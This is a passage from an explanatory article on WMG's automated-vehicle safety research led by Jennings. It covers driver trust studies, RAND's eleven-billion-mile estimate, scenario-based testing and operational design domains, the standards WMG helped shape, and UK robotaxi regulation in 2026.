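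### Later evidence

Trust can recover from a failure without any explanation. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated Level 3 car, told them nothing about its limits and asked them eight times per drive how much they trusted it. On the last drive the car swerved towards the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust fell at once and then recovered fully. Some of the rise at Warwick could be the same kind of recovery, though the car in Ebinger's study went back to driving reliably, unlike the weak system at Warwick.

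In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025), Petkac, Sato and colleagues argued that questionnaires miss aspects of trust that behaviour reveals. They inferred trust from where 25 drivers put their hands, assuming that hands higher on the steering wheel meant less trust. Drivers with a Level 2 system appeared less trusting than those with a Level 3 system. However, the researchers had told only the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, so the difference may reflect that instruction more than distrust.

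DeGuzman (2023) challenges informed safety more directly. This doctoral thesis compared two ways of training people to use driver assistance systems, one that taught the system's limitations and one that stressed the driver's own responsibility. In a simulator that also reminded drivers to watch the road, the responsibility training led to fewer long glances at another task and earlier takeovers when a conflict was developing. The limitations training did not have these benefits, and interviews suggested that it might put off people who had never used the systems. The cars DeGuzman studied need constant supervision, as did the weak system at Warwick. For such cars, telling drivers to keep watching may help more than listing what the system cannot do.

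## Testing standards and research leadership, 2018 to 2026

The trust experiment staged five hazards on one simulated route. Before an automated vehicle goes on public roads, someone has to judge how it will handle many more situations. Letting it drive and counting the crashes is impractical because it would need to drive 11 billion miles to prove that it was even 20% safer than a human driver, according to the University of Warwick's *Accelerating the safe deployment of automated driving technologies* (2022), an account of research that Jennings led at WMG.

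### Eleven billion miles

The figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and supposed that automated vehicles had a true rate 20% lower, or 0.872. They asked how far the vehicles would have to drive for a statistical test to show the difference. The test needed 95% confidence, which leaves a 5% risk of calling the vehicles safer when they are only as safe as human drivers, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

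The number of miles needed is *n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − λ))², where *H* is the human death rate per mile, λ is the automated vehicles' rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to 95% confidence and 80% power. This gives about 11.3 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph covers 100 × 25 × 24 × 365 = 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 518 years. Over that distance, the automated vehicles would be involved in about 99 deaths, compared with 124 for human drivers.

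The University of Warwick's summary leaves out that the 11 billion miles apply only to deaths. Showing a 20% improvement in reported crashes, which are much more common, would take 65 million miles, or three years for the same fleet. By the same formula, showing that vehicles had halved the death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles, because a bigger improvement is easier to detect.

The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 11.3 billion miles in about 18 years.

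Researchers can compare crash rates only after automated vehicles have driven many miles among the public, as robotaxis have since done. Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*, reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities. The study also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needed improvement.

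Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other methods as well, including simulation. One of their examples was a 2015 paper by Khastgir, Birrell, Dhadyalla and Jennings on WMG's 3xD simulator.

### One scenario in five stages

Scenario-based testing assesses an automated vehicle by how it handles chosen situations rather than by how far it has driven. The University of Warwick divides the work into five stages: create, format, store, execute and use. A motorway accident described in *Scenario Description Language for Automated Driving Systems* (2020), by Zhang, Khastgir and Jennings, illustrates each stage.

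To create the scenario, the three researchers took a record from STATS19, a public dataset of British road accidents, and kept the 14 variables most relevant to a test. In the recorded accident, one vehicle was overtaking another on a dry motorway with a 70 mph limit, in daylight and fine weather. The record did not explain how the accident happened, so the researchers assumed a plausible sequence in which the overtaking car moved into the other car's lane and slowed down, while the other car carried on without braking.

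Accident records also contain little about mistakes that only a machine would make. Hazard-based testing, which Khastgir, Birrell, Dhadyalla and Jennings proposed in 2018, starts from how a system fails instead of how it works. For the motorway scenario, engineers might ask what could make an automated car brake too late, then use each answer to create another version of the test. For example, the car's camera might not register the overtaking car until that car has fully crossed the lane marking, or low sun might hide it.

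The WMG team has looked for such failures with Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe control decisions in a design. *Domain Knowledge Distillation from Large Language Model* (Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2023), which Jennings co-wrote, acknowledges that the method takes too much expert effort to use on a large scale. Another WMG team, including Jennings, worked on generating scenarios from the rules of the road in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation* (Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues, 2024).

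The format stage has to serve both regulators, who want descriptions that non-specialists can understand and compare between manufacturers, and simulators, which need exact instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a language with two levels. Level 1 describes the scenario in words, with general terms such as "deceleration". Level 2 is machine-readable and gives speeds, positions and other details as single values or ranges. Both follow the pattern "actor is doing action in scenery when context".

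At Level 2, each movement of a vehicle combines an absolute manoeuvre, such as changing lane to the left, with a relative one, such as cutting in. Nine absolute and four relative manoeuvres give 36 combinations. The language also uses eight positions to record where one vehicle is relative to the other, because a car that moves left may end up either in front of the car in that lane or behind it. Because the cut-in is defined relative to the car under test, it still happens when that car changes speed. If both cars followed fixed timetables, a small change could prevent the cut-in.

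WMG developed the Safety Pool Scenario Database to store scenarios. The University of Warwick calls it the world's largest public database for exchanging scenarios, though it gives no count. With a shared database, a regulator could set several manufacturers the same cut-in scenario, and one company could test its cars against a situation another had contributed.

The execute stage takes place in a simulator or on a test track. A Level 2 description might allow lanes between 3.5 and 4.5 metres wide, but a single run needs one width. Zhang and colleagues wrote software that picks values from such ranges and turns them into test cases for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used it to check that their descriptions of vehicle movements would run. Checking the descriptions of roads was harder, because little software could build the scene automatically.

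The last stage uses the results to judge safety. Suppose an automated car and the car overtaking it are both travelling at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres a second, when the overtaking car cuts in and immediately brakes. If the automated car brakes equally hard but starts *t* seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 31.3*t* metres before both have stopped. To avoid a collision, it has to start braking within 0.64 seconds if the gap is 20 metres, or 1.28 seconds if it is 40 metres. Running the scenario with many gaps shows where the car begins to fail, which is more useful than knowing that it passed one test.

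Judging the whole vehicle from such results is more difficult. Jennings also co-authored *Augmenting Scenario Description Languages for Intelligence Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Tang, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2024), which points out that the usual pass-or-fail marking makes the root cause of a failure hard to find and gives no statistical guarantee that the testing was sufficient.

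### What the vehicle is designed for

The meaning of a failed test depends on the vehicle's ODD, the conditions it was designed for. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a system that may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. The cut-in at 70 mph (113 km/h) is outside that ODD. A car with this system should not be driving itself at that speed, so a useful test checks whether it detects that limit and responds safely. In *Writing Accessible and Correct Test Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues), a WMG team including Jennings also treats scenarios both inside and outside the ODD as part of safety assessment.

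Standards give engineers a common list of attributes, such as road type, rainfall and lighting, for describing an operational design domain (ODD). WMG's scenario language takes its terms for roads and weather from one such standard, ISO 34503, so the same words can describe both where a vehicle may drive and what a test contains.

Shakeri objects to the use of the term "ODD taxonomy" for the lists in ISO 34503 and the British specification BSI PAS 1883. The lists describe driving conditions in general, while an ODD covers only the conditions that one particular vehicle can handle, and it changes whenever engineers change the sensors or the design. The objection is mainly about terminology, but someone who confuses the two could think that a vehicle can cope with every condition on the list.

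### No list is complete

The main objection to scenario-based testing is that nobody can list everything a vehicle might meet. Ten attributes with five possible values each give nearly ten million combinations, even without counting vehicle movements. Zhang and colleagues accept that experts cannot be sure of identifying every scenario, and that recorded data do not capture every aspect of one. Aoki, Tomita and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems*, state that testing all scenarios in advance is impossible.

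They respond by narrowing the range and then covering what remains systematically. The ODD rules out much of the range, since a vehicle that drives only on motorways needs no tests at zebra crossings. Aoki and colleagues then draw the positions and moves available to each car in a diagram, and a computer lists every possible sequence. For two cars that each make two moves, there are six. The list covers every sequence the diagram allows, but it includes a road event such as a ladder falling off a lorry only if someone thought to put it in the diagram.

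Even a very long list of scenarios does not show how often each one happens. A vehicle that passes 990 tests out of 1,000 could be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how common the other ten situations are in traffic. Driving on real roads supplies that information. In the same mailing-list discussion, another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argued that road mileage should add to the evidence gathered before a vehicle's release, rather than having to prove safety by itself. Kalra and Paddock also recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in, and expected some uncertainty to remain.

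Scenario tests are therefore most useful for identifying unsafe vehicles. Failing a realistic scenario within its operational design domain is a strong reason to keep a vehicle off the road, but passing every listed scenario is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### Standards, trials and a cost forecast

In May 2022, the University of Warwick published the fullest account of what this work achieved, to show the impact of its research. The university says WMG's work fed directly into 13 national and international standards, including ISO 22737, for automated driving at low speed, and BSI PAS 1883, for describing an ODD. It does not explain which parts of the standards came from WMG.

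According to the same account, the standards enabled trials in Canada, Japan and the UK in which more than 23,000 members of the public travelled over 20,000 km in total. An official at Canada's transport ministry, Transport Canada, said the Canadian trials would have been "fundamentally impossible" without ISO 22737, because it provided a way to collect evidence on whether the shuttles were roadworthy. This is good evidence that the standard was useful to a regulator. The trials prove little about safety, since 20,000 km is about a millionth of RAND's 11 billion miles.

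The chief technology officer of Aurrigo, WMG's partner in the earlier INTACT project, expected WMG's virtual testing to help cut the cost of Aurrigo's automated vehicles by 55%. Customers using the vehicles at scale would save an estimated 70%, because one person could supervise several of them. Both figures are Aurrigo's forecasts, not measured results, and the 70% saving also depends on whether one person can supervise several vehicles safely.

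Jennings said in the same account that WMG was using its research to help create regulation that "enables commercial innovation" and brings investment and jobs, while keeping out unsafe technology. These aims can conflict when a strict test would delay a product. WMG worked with both regulators and companies that would have to meet the standards, so it had practical knowledge of both sides but also a reason to keep them satisfied.

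### Jennings and Khastgir

The University of Warwick names Jennings as the overall leader of the research. Siddartha Khastgir, then WMG's Head of Verification and Validation, was the spokesperson for the ODD work in the 2022 account. Khastgir was also first author on the 2018 paper on hazard-based testing and on the trust study behind informed safety. Xizhe Zhang was first author on the scenario language paper, with Khastgir and Jennings as co-authors.

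Khastgir is now a professor and Head of Safe Autonomy, according to the University of Warwick's *Safe Autonomy* page. The team's engineers work on system safety, scenario generation and simulation. Jennings's role is best described as leading the wider research programme and contributing to its papers, while Khastgir led much of the technical work on safety testing.

Two of the papers Jennings co-wrote studied AI models. In 2023 Tang and colleagues used the free version of ChatGPT to build an ontology, a structured list of driving concepts and how they relate, from which software might later generate scenarios. Over ten rounds it produced a useful hierarchy but also deleted relevant concepts such as "cone" and "junction", and human supervision usually improved the results. In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured how often small random changes to a prompt, such as typing "daog"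 for "dog", alter the pictures that an image generator produces. Because the same prompt gives a different picture each time, they generated a set of pictures from both the original and the altered prompt, scored how well each set matched the original prompt, and tested whether the altered prompt scored lower. Repeating this for many typing errors gave an estimate, with a stated level of confidence, of how often such errors make no difference. Pass-or-fail scenario tests lack this kind of statistical estimate, although the experiments were on images, not driving.

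### Research director and mentor

In February 2020, when James interviewed him, Jennings was WMG's interim Director of Research and head of its Intelligent Vehicles Research Directorate. In the interim post, he effectively managed all research-active staff. As of August 2026, WMG listed him as Pro-Dean (Director) Research and part of the senior group that runs the department under its dean, Kerry Kirwan. It is unclear when his WMG colleague Mehrdad Dianati held a similar title, or whether their terms overlapped.

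Besides building project teams by expertise, Jennings guides doctoral students. According to James, he dislikes the word "supervisor" and prefers to act as a mentor, because he thinks students have to drive their own projects and feel able to. James also says that many people developed their careers in Jennings's groups before leading their own research. Khastgir's progress from co-author to team leader fits that description. But the recruitment firm's profile includes no comments from students or colleagues, so it is better evidence of how Jennings sees his role than of how well he performs it.

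### Self-driving rules in late 2026

Britain now has a legal route to driverless taxis. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force on 15 May 2026, along with a permit scheme for automated passenger services. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme, which allows driverless trials.

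The first service in London began on 3 September, when Uber and Wayve, a British company that develops driving software, started carrying paying passengers. Transport for London had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, not through the driverless permit process. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and is legally responsible for the journey. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to Nordqvist's *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (2026). As of 4 September, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process.

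The government grants these permits, but in London it also needs Transport for London's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) notes that Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's more complex roads. In WMG's terms, this is a question about the ODD, because a low crash rate in one set of conditions is limited evidence about safety in another.

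The government has also drafted a Statement of Safety Principles to guide the authorisation and monitoring of automated vehicles. According to the *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, a transport technology association that supports the draft, the principles include responding to hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, and operating within defined limits. Scenario tests and ODDs are well suited to checking whether vehicles meet these principles. WMG had earlier supported the Department for Transport and the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, on automated vehicle policy, but its influence on the current draft is unclear.

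WMG also helps explain the technology to the public. A principal engineer in Khastgir's Safe Autonomy team is head of operations at PAVE UK, a partnership for public education about automated vehicles. *UK Self-Driving Leap* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that Wayve, Nissan and Uber joined the partnership in May 2026. All three companies stand to gain if people trust self-driving vehicles more, whereas the aim of informed safety was for people to trust the vehicles only as far as their abilities justify.
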